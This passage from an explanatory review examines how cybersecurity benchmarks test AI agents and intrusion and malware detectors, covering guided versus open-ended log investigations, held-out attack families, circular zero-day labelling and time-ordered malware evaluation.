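| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any log records. Kassianik and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with models having seen the answers in training. A model may also be able to work out some answers from general knowledge, for instance when a question names the ransomware and the model knows how that ransomware behaves. Either way, these points don't show that the model can investigate, and the knowledge behind them would be of little use against an attack that nobody had written about.

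Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% from the question alone and 88.4% with tools, which suggests that an agent can do well on this benchmark mostly by investigating. However, the difference between the two scores is not a reliable measure of investigative skill. Claude Opus 4.8 might have found answers in the logs that it could also remember, and a model may score low from the question alone because it declines to guess without evidence.

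The order of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. In July 2026 the researchers reran the three GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI had verified their account, and Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. This drop is larger than the gap between the first and fifth models in the table, and the researchers can't tell whether the verification, the date or something on OpenAI's side caused it.

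Agents that searched more did not necessarily score better. Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls across the whole benchmark, counting all three attempts at each question. DeepSeek v4 Flash, with double the spending limit, made 4,938 and earned 73.9% of the points. Kassianik and colleagues found that the extra calls often came after an agent had already missed the important evidence. In a guided test, an agent can at least learn from a rejected answer that something is wrong.

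### Newer questions, but still questions

*Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) presents a benchmark that the network company Cisco released on 2 December 2026. It has 1,294 challenges in attacking systems, investigating intrusions and repairing flaws, and Cisco has tested 28 models on it. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes the defensive part. It has 37 scenarios with 325 questions, in which agents examine Windows telemetry, reconstruct what intruders did and analyse phishing campaigns. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score for investigating incidents, 76.6%. On the questions about hunting for threats in Windows telemetry, no model scored above 64.3%.

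Cisco says Sec-ACE aims to test whether an agent can reach "an answer it does not already know". This rules out tests of textbook knowledge but still allows guidance. Yang and Karbasi explain that every task gives the agent "a concrete objective" and that defensive answers are graded against an answer key. Each scenario has about nine questions, so an agent can safely assume that something happened. Sec-ACE is therefore a guided test, although its agents have to choose their own tools and recover from their own mistakes.

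Ten of the 28 models have no attack scores, mostly because their providers refused such tasks or do not serve them. Those ten hold seven of the eight best defence scores, so a shortlist based on attack results would have left out most of the best defenders.

### Taking the questions away

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests threat hunting, which means searching for intruders without an alert to start from. It uses recordings of 106 attack procedures from a public collection. A simulator combined these into longer campaigns, shifted the times and disguised the names of users and machines, so that a model could not simply recall the originals.

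In each episode, the agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. It searches them by writing queries, then submits the exact times of the events it considers malicious. For example, it might search for every program a word processor started, notice a command tool among them, and look up what else the same user's account did in the next ten minutes. The agent gets no list of questions that would alert it if it had overlooked, say, the theft of a password.

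To pass, a model needs a detection rate of at least 50% on every ATT&CK tactic. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as getting in or collecting data. Chona and colleagues consider this pass mark the least a company should require before letting an agent work unsupervised. They ran five models on 26 campaigns, and none passed. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one that led on BOTS v1, did best. It correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average and reached 50% on five of 13 tactics. The other four models did not reach 50% on any tactic, and no run found every malicious event.

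Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their investigations early because they had concluded that the task was complete. Agents in this test aren't told how many malicious events there are, so they can mistake the first few for the whole attack. Real defenders don't know the number either, which is probably the best reason to think that the gap between guided and open-ended results partly reflects a real weakness in the agents.

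The test does include some hints, though. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes giving agents a threat briefing, a database and a limit of 50 queries. Asking agents to find the malicious events also implies that there are some, so the benchmark measures how much of an attack an agent can find but not whether it can tell that an attack has occurred. An agent that assumed every network was under attack would not score worse here, but it would raise false alarms on a healthy network.

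The people who built the test have a commercial interest in the result. Ambuj Kumar, one of the three authors, is co-founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting. In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, Kumar argues that models fail "out of the box" and need outside intelligence, which Simbian calls a "harness". This is software around the model that supplies context and keeps the investigation structured, and it is a large part of what a company like Simbian offers. The results may well be correct, but Simbian benefits when unaided models fail, and its staff chose the pass mark and the scoring.

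The published runs also predate much stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They cover models available in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7. The 64.3% score on Windows telemetry in Sec-ACE comes from newer models, but it measures question answering, so it doesn't show how much open-ended hunting has improved.

### How can the same model score 3.8% and 46%?

Simbian also published a larger run with 11 models, from which the press reported a much higher figure. According to Jacobs, Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, with 63% on its best tactic and 25% on collecting data. Black Hat MEA gives two results for the model in this run, a "coverage" score of 0.46 and 4.49% of the flags. The 4.49% is the figure to compare with the earlier 3.8%. The 46% is a different measure, so it does not show that the model came close to the 50% pass mark.

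Neither article defines coverage. If the model had found at least a quarter of the events in every tactic, it would have found at least a quarter of all events, however unevenly they were spread, but it found less than a twentieth. Averaging over many campaigns could explain part of the mismatch, but a simpler explanation is that coverage counts something larger than single events, such as steps of an attack for which the agent found at least one event. For example, if an attack has ten steps that each leave 100 records, an agent that flags eight records in each of five steps has covered 50% of the steps and flagged 4% of the records.

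*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave three language models logs from a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious programs safely. When the models had to name the ATT&CK techniques shown in the logs, their F1 was as high as 0.72. When they had to list the malicious files, addresses and other traces, they found only 363 to 461 of 1,472. Models seem to be much better at recognising what an attacker did than at listing every trace of it.

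Mixing the two measures produces misleading comparisons. Jacobs compares the 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a detection rate of around 2% for GPT-5, which makes Claude Opus 4.6 look more than 20 times as good. In Black Hat MEA's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 found twice as many flags as GPT-5 (4.49% against 2.24%) and had nearly three times the coverage (0.46 against 0.17). It also cost $17.98 per run, compared with $1.07 for GPT-5.

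If coverage does count steps, it is probably closer to what a defending team needs. One correct flag can be enough to start an investigation, and to remove an intruder the team needs to know each step but not every record. The 3.8% therefore understates how useful the agents would be as a source of alarms. However, neither figure accounts for false alarms, so an agent that also flagged thousands of harmless events could have the same scores.

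### An answer key made from known rules

To score the agents, Chona and colleagues needed an answer key showing which of the about 100,000 records were malicious. They derived it from Sigma, a public library of detection rules written by the security community. Each rule describes a pattern in the logs, such as a particular program running with particular options. People who record an attack know which commands they gave, but tracing the effects by hand through that many records would take a very long time. Applying the rules is faster and treats every record in the same way.

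A rule covers only what its writer had in mind. MITRE (2026) gives the example of an intruder who schedules a task so that Windows will run a program later. The intruder can do this with the command-line tool schtasks.exe, with PowerShell or by editing the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The technique is the same each time, but the activity leading up to it differs. A rule that looks for schtasks.exe would miss an intruder who edited the Registry.

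If a recorded attack uses the Registry and no Sigma rule matches it, the answer key treats those records as harmless. An agent that spots them earns nothing, and it loses points if the scoring penalises false alarms. A rule may also match an administrator's ordinary work, in which case an agent that correctly ignores it will appear to have missed an attack. Some of the events that the five models "missed" may have been ordinary work, though it is unlikely that most were.

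If the answer key consists of exactly the records that the rules match, a simple program that runs those rules would score 100%, yet it would be useless against an attack they don't cover. The benchmark therefore measures how closely an agent's results match those of existing rules. The most valuable agent against unforeseen attacks is one that correctly flags records the rules miss, but this key can't distinguish those detections from false alarms.

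How much the rules miss depends on the data. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Sigma rules identified 37 of 254 labelled techniques and reported another 160 that were not in the labels, for an F1 of 0.16. That comparison puts Sigma at a disadvantage because its rules expect Windows event logs, and the researchers had to convert sandbox reports into that form. The Cyber Defense Benchmark uses real Windows logs and well-known attack procedures, so the rules should do better there. Even so, language models clearly beat the rules at recognising techniques in *A SoK for SoCs*, which casts some doubt on the benchmark's answer key.

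Benchmark builders can also get the answers by staging the attacks themselves, without relying on existing rules to work out what happened. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, has agents read threat reports and write new detection rules, which it evaluates using emulated attacks on Linux and cloud systems. But this is a guided test because the agent starts from a report that describes the threat, and a rule written from such a report is for an attack that somebody has already seen.

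### Insiders made by a simulator

OrgForge-IT takes staging attacks furthest. It tests whether agents can find insiders, meaning employees who misuse their access. A program simulates 51 days at a company and determines everything that happens, while a language model only writes the text of messages and emails. Whenever the program makes an employee do something suspicious, it records the correct label in a separate file hidden from the agent. The labels are therefore complete and don't depend on a detection rule recognising each act. Of the 2,904 records in the main dataset, 106 are signs of a threat.

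There are three insiders. Jordan carelessly puts a password or key into shared code. Tasha, who is disgruntled, reads other departments' files and works at odd hours. Jax, who is malicious, copies company files over several days, compresses them and moves them out. Jax also phones a colleague, Chris, and soon afterwards somebody logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device.

Flynt tested ten models. All ten identified Tasha and Jax, connected the phone call with the login and reconstructed how the files were copied. Eight also named Chris as a suspect. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared Chris because they noticed that Chris's normal sessions had continued on the usual devices that day. These two had an F1 of 1, and the other eight had 0.80. The entire gap comes from wrongly suspecting Chris, since one error changes F1 this much when there are so few insiders.

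Unlike the Cyber Defense Benchmark, OrgForge-IT also tests models on a clean period before any insider starts to misbehave, when every suspicion is a false alarm. Most of the models suspected one of the 48 innocent employees in this period. Llama 3.3 70B suspected 39, which would use up any team's capacity to investigate alerts. It caught the insiders largely by suspecting nearly everybody, yet its final F1 was 0.80, the same as that of seven other models.

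Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on OrgForge-IT and 3.8% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, so a difference in models can't explain the gap. OrgForge-IT has far fewer records, and its main score counts people rather than events. It also gives more help, because the agent that makes the final judgement receives detailed definitions of the behaviours to look for. Flynt found that structured instructions let smaller models detect the phone trick.

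The data contain hints as well. Every suspicious login has a field indicating that no corroborating activity is expected, and the last record of the file theft includes the day the theft began. Ordinary logs would not contain these fields. An agent could use them much as the Android malware detector used the address of Google's app store.

When a benchmark's builder creates the data, the labels can be complete, but the builder still has to think of everything that can happen. Flynt chose all eight of OrgForge-IT's suspicious behaviours in advance. Flynt's own test pipeline shows how easily such choices leave something out. Its main path passes an employee on for investigation only after two separate warning signs, and Jordan produced only one. Flynt had to add a separate scan for exposed passwords and keys, and left Jordan out of the main scores.

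## What happens when a whole attack family is kept out of training?

Benchmark builders can test a detector on unfamiliar attacks by removing every example of one attack family from the training data and then testing the detector on that family. In one such test, published in November 2026, four detectors that caught at least 99.9% of familiar attacks caught on average only 23% to 76% of the attacks in a missing family. Two other papers from the same year report much better results, but one left close relatives of a missing attack in the training data, and the other appears to have labelled attacks as new by a rule that a detector can learn without detecting anything new.

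### How the test works

Suppose a dataset contains harmless traffic and K attack families. The experimenter takes these steps:

1. Remove every example of one family from the training data.
2. Train a fresh detector on the harmless traffic and the other K − 1 families.
3. Set the detector's threshold on separate harmless traffic, so that it flags a fixed share, such as 1%.
4. Run the detector on the missing family and record its detection rate.
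5. Return that family to the training data, remove the next one, and repeat until every family has been missing once.

Leaving each attack family out of training in turn gives one detection rate per family, D₁ to Dₖ, and these are usually averaged as (D₁ + … + Dₖ)/K. The experimenter has to set the detection threshold without looking at the missing family, because a defender cannot adjust a detector to an attack that hasn't happened yet.

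Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) formalised a version of this procedure in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* and called the result the "Zero-day Detection Rate". The name is misleading because the test covers new attack families, not unknown flaws. Their detectors caught most of the attack classes left out of training, and the classes they missed had features distributed very differently from those of the training attacks. For comparison, they describe an earlier experiment in which Snort, a program that searches traffic for known attacks using fixed rules, detected 17% of 183 attacks that its rules did not cover, so even a system that learns nothing can score above zero.

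### Four detectors and six families

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran the test on the version of CIC-IDS2017 with corrected records and labels. Zaro first removed exact duplicates, which greatly reduced the number of port scans. A scan sends nearly the same probe to one port after another, so most of its records are copies. The corrected data that Campos used had 230,869 records of port scans and infiltration attacks combined, and 7,731 remained after Zaro's cleaning.

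Two of the four detectors combine many decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about a connection's features. A random forest combines its trees' votes, while XGBoost builds each new tree to correct earlier trees' errors. The other two, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, are small neural networks. Zaro set every threshold to flag 1% of harmless connections, which assumes a generous alert budget (the number of alerts a defending team can examine).

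The table gives average detection rates over five runs. "Altered" attacks are known attacks that Zaro changed slightly to make them harder to detect. For these attacks, the table shows each detector's worst result.

| Attacks in the test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known families, altered | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
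| Unseen: denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen: distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unseen: port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen: password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Unseen: botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Unseen: web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six unseen families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

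Distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target at once, is the only family that every detector caught. Zaro attributes this to its traffic volumes, which resemble those of the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data. The reverse did not hold for the neural networks, which caught only about 4% of the ordinary attacks after training on the distributed ones. This may be because the dataset has five ordinary attacks, made with different tools, but only one distributed attack, which gives a detector less variety to learn from. But the tree-based detectors caught about 98% or more in both directions, so the kind of model matters too.

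The average weights every attack family equally, so web attacks, with 32 test connections per run, count as much as distributed denial of service, with 5,000. Weighting every connection equally instead raises XGBoost's rate from 40.2% to 70.0%. Both figures are correct, but 40.2% is more relevant to a defender who doesn't know which family will come next.

Even 70.0% is well below the 91.2% that XGBoost reached when Campos kept whole campaigns out of the same corrected data. That test was easier, because about four fifths of the attack records had another campaign with the same label in the training data. XGBoost's settings may also explain some of the gap. In Campos's test, its detection rate fell to 79.2% when each tree could make up to seven checks in a row instead of three. Zaro allowed eight, so a simpler version might have caught more of the unseen families.

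### Caught in one run and missed in the next

Some of the averages do not match the result of any single run. The FT-Transformer's 17.6% for botnets is the average of one run in which it caught 88.2% of the connections and four in which it caught none. The random forest caught more than 80% of the unseen port scans in two runs and less than 26% in the other three. The runs differed only in random choices, such as which connections the program sampled for training, so a researcher who tested the random forest once could have reported either 85% or 23%.

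This probably happens because the training data does little to determine how a model classifies connections unlike any in it. Small differences in training can therefore greatly shift the boundary between "harmless" and "malicious" for such connections. Since the connections in one family tend to resemble each other, a shift can change the classification of nearly all of them at once.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, found similar swings in a test on web requests. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, without one of seven families of web attack. In one family, path traversal, the attacker asks a web server for files outside the folders it is meant to share. When this family was left out, ModernBERT flagged between 50% and 81% of path-traversal requests over ten training runs, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. It flagged nearly all of them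 when the family was in its training data. Not all the misses were borderline, because the models trained without path traversal gave 37% to 60% of these requests, depending on the run, less than a 5% probability of being malicious.

### A high AUROC with few detections

XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 for unseen port scans but caught only about 10% of them. AUROC is high when attacks score above most harmless connections, but an attack raises an alert only if it scores above almost all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless connections and the threshold allows ten false alarms. A port scan that scores above 950 of the connections counts as 0.95 in the average that gives the AUROC, but it raises no alert because the other 50 score higher.

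Port scans may be especially prone to this. According to *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), 99.6% of the port-scan connections in CIC-IDS2017 have no variation in packet size in one direction, but the same is true of 57.8% of harmless connections. A single probe can easily pass for an ordinary connection that got little response. A scan stands out mainly because one machine sends many probes, and a detector that scores each connection separately cannot detect that pattern.

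An alternative is to train a detector only on harmless traffic, so that every attack family is equally new to it. Zaro tried two such detectors. An isolation forest measures how easily random yes-or-no questions separate a connection from the rest, and an autoencoder compresses each connection's features and measures how badly it reconstructs them. With the same 1% false-positive rate, the isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of attacks across the six families and the autoencoder caught 4.6%. The other four detectors all did better on average.

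Harmless traffic includes many odd connections, and an attack has to look odder than 99% of harmless traffic to raise an alert. The autoencoder caught only 0.6% of distributed denial of service traffic, despite an AUROC of 0.959 for it. Knowledge of other attacks helps a detector tell dangerous oddities from harmless ones, at least when the new attack resembles an old one. Port scans were an exception, as the isolation forest caught 61.0% of them, more than any detector trained on other attacks.

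### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Zaro repeated the test on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the full name of CIC-IDS2018, with three of the detectors and three runs each.

| Detector | Known families | Known families, altered | Average of six unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 96.3% | 28.5% |

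The drop is smaller for the tree-based detectors, which missed mainly port scans and web attacks. XGBoost caught all of the unseen password guessing here but only 4.2% of it in the 2017 data. The general finding is therefore more consistent across datasets than the results for particular families, and one dataset isn't enough to conclude that XGBoost can't recognise password guessing.

Zaro's main experiment split the connections at random. Leakage between the training and test data cannot help a detector with a family that is missing from training, but it may inflate the results for known attacks. Zaro therefore also trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. They still caught 96.2% to 99.8% of the known attacks. Average detection of unseen families fell to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. The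 false-positive rate rose from its 1% target to 1.4–1.6%, because the later harmless traffic differed from the traffic used to set the threshold.

The study has other limits. The neural networks are small and were trained for only ten passes through the data, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a larger model could do. The test data included few connections from botnets and web attacks, and Zaro draws no conclusions about either family. The two datasets contain similar attacks, so the second is a weaker check than data from an unrelated source would be.

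### Altered attacks are a poor substitute for new ones

Labelled examples of new attacks are scarce, so some researchers create artificial ones by altering known attacks. Zaro planned to do this too, and added the held-out families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, and Zaro made the mismatch the subject of the study.

An attacker can change the size and timing of the packets it sends, but has much less control over how the target replies. Zaro therefore altered only 42 of the 82 features. In the main comparison, a typical feature could roughly double at most. Within that limit, several methods searched for the changes that would make an attack seem least suspicious. One went through the features in random order, nudged each up or down, and kept the change if the suspicion score fell.

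For the tree-based detectors, Zaro also used an exact solver, which can prove that no permitted combination of changes would get a particular connection past the detector. It proved this for at least 99.8% of the connections tested on the random forest and practically all of those tested on XGBoost. Both detectors are therefore hard to fool in this way, at least within the limits Zaro set.

Most of the altered connections could not have occurred on a real network, because their features were inconsistent with each other. For example, the bytes per second might no longer equal the total bytes divided by the duration. Zaro reran most of the attacks with these relations enforced and got almost the same results, so the inconsistency doesn't explain why the detectors did so well.

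A more likely explanation is that a slightly altered flood is still close to the flood in the training data, whereas a new family may be far from any known attack. Blending the features of two known families didn't solve this, since the detectors still caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of the blends.

A test with altered attacks doesn't reliably show which detector will be best at catching unseen ones. The random forest and XGBoost did equally well on altered attacks, but the random forest caught nearly twice as many unseen attacks. The FT-Transformer beat the 1D-CNN on altered attacks but did slightly worse on unseen families. Detecting altered attacks is a separate ability that is still worth testing, because real attackers do disguise known methods.

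### Rejecting unfamiliar traffic

Open-set methods let a detector label an input "unknown", rather than "harmless" or a known kind of attack, when it does not fit any class in the training data. In the simplest version, a classifier gives each known class a probability, and an input counts as unknown if even the highest probability is low. This can fail because a classifier can give a known class a very high probability even when the input is unlike anything it was trained on.

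Zaro tried this with the two tree-based detectors at the same 1% false-positive rate. Average detection of families left out of training increased from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost but fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest. Most of XGBoost's gain came from botnets, where its detection rate rose from 20.6% to 89.9%.

More elaborate methods change how the classifier learns. *RPM-Net* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network with a "reciprocal point" for each known class, which represents what that class is not. Training pushes examples of each class away from its reciprocal point, towards the edge of the space in which the network places its inputs, and leaves the middle open for unfamiliar inputs. The system labels an input unknown if it is too close to every reciprocal point.

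On CIC-IDS2017, with four attack classes left out of training, RPM-Net and an older method called EVM both had an AUROC of 0.960. Their AUPR-OUT scores differed widely, at 0.652 for RPM-Net and 0.297 for EVM. AUPR-OUT averages the precision of "unknown" labels over all possible detection rates, so it falls when many of those labels are applied to familiar traffic. RPM-Net's "unknown" labels were therefore much more trustworthy, which AUROC alone would not have shown.

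Better training on known classes can also make it harder to recognise unknown ones. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, studied software that identifies which application produced encrypted traffic. When two rejection methods were set to accept the same share of known traffic, rejection by low probability let through 61% of traffic from unknown applications, and rejection by distance from the known classes let through 34%. But rejection improved further when they removed the parts of training meant to pull each class together and push different classes apart. A plausible reason is that a network trained to separate known classes learns to discard features that don't help with that, including features that would have set an unknown class apart. The data contained no attacks, so it is uncertain how far this applies to intrusion detection.

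Detectors can also apply the "unknown" label very unevenly across attack families. In a held-out-family test on UNSW-NB15, the detector in *VX-One* (2026) applied it to as little as 3% of one missing family and as much as 92% of another.

### A better method or an easier test?

*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results among these studies. Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart. Ordinary versions do this for every class, but the paper's method, CLAD, groups only the harmless examples and pushes the known attacks away from them. A new connection is suspicious if it lands far from the centre of the harmless traffic.

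CLAD was tested on Lycos2017, another corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Half of each class went into training and half into the test set, except for two attacks that appeared only in the test set: Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw to read a server's memory, and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. Averaged over these two attacks and 20 training runs, CLAD had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.936 for the best earlier method. It could have caught 95% of the new attacks while flagging only 0.5% of harmless traffic, so it would also have done well at Zaro's 1% limit.

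The results for each attack are more revealing than the average.

| Method | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Ordinary neural classifier | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| Autoencoder trained on harmless traffic | 0.995 | 0.686 |

SQL injection was hardly new to the detectors, because two other kinds of web attack were still in the training data. The ordinary classifier ranked it almost perfectly, despite having no special method for new attacks. When Zaro removed all the web attacks from training, XGBoost caught only 8.7% of them. Heartbleed was unlike the known attacks, and the ordinary classifier ranked it as less suspicious than harmless traffic in about 93% of comparisons. But it was also very unlike harmless traffic, so the autoencoder found it easily. Older methods could therefore handle SQL injection and Heartbleed separately, while CLAD handled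 both with one model.

That is a real advantage, but it is based on very little data. The smallest classes in Lycos2017 have as few as 11 connections, and related versions of the dataset contain 11 Heartbleed connections and 13 SQL injection connections. The result therefore probably depends on about two dozen malicious connections. Repeating the training 20 times shows that the method is stable, but it adds no new attacks.

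Wilkie and colleagues also did not set a threshold, and setting one could be difficult in practice. In another experiment, which left two other attack classes out of training, the average distance from the centre was 0.004 for harmless traffic, 0.043 for the new attacks and 1.92 for the known ones. The new attacks were much closer to harmless traffic than to known attacks, so a small change in a network's ordinary traffic might hide them.

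How new a held-out attack is to a detector depends on how broadly the experimenter defines a family. *Jev-IDS* (2026), for example, counts an attack in NSL-KDD as novel if its exact type is absent from training, even if other attacks in the same broad category are present. By this definition, 300 of the test's 1,126 attack records are novel. A high score on such a test may only mean that the detector recognises attacks similar to those it was trained on.

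### When the detector's own yardstick defines novelty

Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System*, report 99.07% accuracy on unseen attacks and a zero-day detection rate of 93.94%. They used anomaly detectors to find unusual traffic in two collections of traffic from internet-connected devices, then compared the results and kept about 10,000 records that lay furthest apart. They used these records to train a program by trial and error, with a point for each correct answer and a penalty for each wrong one.

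The problem is how they decided which records were zero-day attacks. Their "distance-based ground truth" counts every point at or beyond a threshold distance as zero-day. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of the points used to set it are zero-day attacks by definition.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 records of one known flood attack. This rule labels the 200 or so furthest from the comparison data "zero-day". A program that learns to measure the same distance will find all 200 and score 100%, even though the data contains no new attacks. Something like this may have happened here, because about 57% of the records selected for training were TCP floods, a well-known kind of denial of service.

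The distance was also a poor guide to whether traffic was malicious. Its AUROC was 0.505 at best, about the same as guessing. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the data containing far more attacks than harmless traffic, but such an imbalance alone does not push an AUROC towards 0.5.

As described, the test behind the 93.94% is circular. The 99.07% is harder to judge. Hossain and colleagues also write that they withheld some attack classes from both collections for testing, which would be a held-out test, but they do not name the classes, report a detection rate for each, or explain how the withheld classes relate to the distance labels. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 99.07% reflects detection of unseen attacks, and it should not be treated as measuring the same thing as Zaro's 76.2%.

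A milder form of circularity occurs when a system learns from labelled examples of newly observed zero-day attacks. Jibunoh and colleagues criticise one such system because those labels do not normally exist when the attack happens. To avoid both problems, evaluators must identify new attacks using something other than the detector's measurements, such as the family's name or the date of the attack, and must not train the detector on those examples.

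### What the experimenter still knows

Even in a sound held-out-family test, the held-out attacks come from the same network as the rest of the data, so they can share accidental clues with the attacks in training. In UNSW-NB15, the "time to live" value of incoming packets alone separates malicious from harmless traffic with an AUROC of 0.989, because of how the builders set up their test network. A detector that relied on this value could catch an unseen family without having learned anything about attacks.

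Kisielewicz and colleagues found a more extreme case in a public web firewall test that sends every attack in the same form of request. A program that used only this form, not the attack text, had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Removing a family from training would not have exposed this, because the missing family's attacks have the same form. The researchers therefore inserted each attack into a real request from ordinary browsing, and the program's AUROC fell to 0.496.

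Language models pose a further difficulty because experimenters can remove a family only from the training they control. Kisielewicz and colleagues also tested Jev and Clef, two commercial models that classify requests without any training on the benchmark. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, both flagged at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, far better than ModernBERT did on path traversal. But the attacks are public and may have been in the models' undisclosed training data.

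To get around this, the researchers tested each model on attacks published after its release. Jev flagged all nine and Clef flagged four out of five, which is encouraging, but the samples are very small. The researchers also made harmless "twins" of recent attack requests by replacing the malicious part with a legitimate value. Jev flagged 37% of these too, so it was partly reacting to the form of the requests.

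Finally, the experimenter knows the missing family from the start. If a developer tries 20 settings and keeps the one that does best on a missing family, the developer has in effect tuned the detector to that family, even though none of its records were in the training data. The experimenter also chooses which families to hold out. Zaro had to leave out infiltration and Heartbleed because only 36 and 11 connections remained after cleaning. The test therefore favours attacks that generate a lot of traffic, though a careful intruder may generate very little.

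## How can a test hold surprises for its own builders?

An experimenter who leaves an attack family out of training still knows which attack the test will contain. Builders can reduce this foreknowledge by training a detector on data from before a certain date and testing it on attacks that came later. They can also keep a set of attacks secret and replace it regularly, or set tasks whose solutions nobody knows, provided that a program can check the answers. Tasks with unknown solutions produce the most genuine surprises, but so far they work for finding software flaws and hardly at all for detecting intruders.

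### Training on the past and testing on the future

Malware researchers have done much of the work on time-ordered tests, because they have large collections of dated files. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They used these to retest two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, under three rules:

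1. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they use.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android.

The table gives F1 scores with and without these rules. The time-ordered tests used apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 and 2016 for testing.

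| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Dates mixed, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When a realistic share of the apps were malware, putting them in chronological order lowered DREBIN's score by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When 90% were malware, the same change hardly mattered, because a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test. MaMaDroid's 0.96 therefore means almost nothing. A benchmark with the right dates but an unrealistic share of malware can still give a poor detector an excellent score.

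Since performance changes over the test period, Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a summary score, the area under time (AUT). If s₁ to sₙ are a detector's scores in N successive months, then

AUT = [(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + … + (sₙ₋₁ + sₙ)/2] / (N − 1)

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9 in the first month, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Its AUT is (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.6, the same as a detector that scores 0.6 every month. A company would prefer the first detector if it could retrain every month and the second if it couldn't, so the monthly scores are worth publishing too. In the study, a deep-learning detector had the best AUT over 24 months, 0.64, but DREBIN beat it for the first few months.

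### How much of the later malware is new?

Researchers call the change in malware over time "drift", and recent measurements of its effect vary widely. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of EMBER, a detector for Windows programs, fell only from 0.948 on samples from mid-2023 to 0.905 on samples from the second half of 2024. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested programs that name the family of an Android sample. One of them, trained on samples from before a 2020 split, named the right family for only 11.5% of the later samples, even though its training data included every family in the test. These tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Even for one task, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) found that the measured drift depended strongly on the time window's length, the classifier's set-up and the choice of samples. Nobody can therefore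 quote a general rate at which detectors go out of date.

Some of the drift is deliberate. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and rework the code until no scanner flags it. New malware is therefore partly selected for its ability to evade existing scanners. But its developers were trying to evade commercial products, so a study's experimental detector might do worse once attackers had a reason to examine it.

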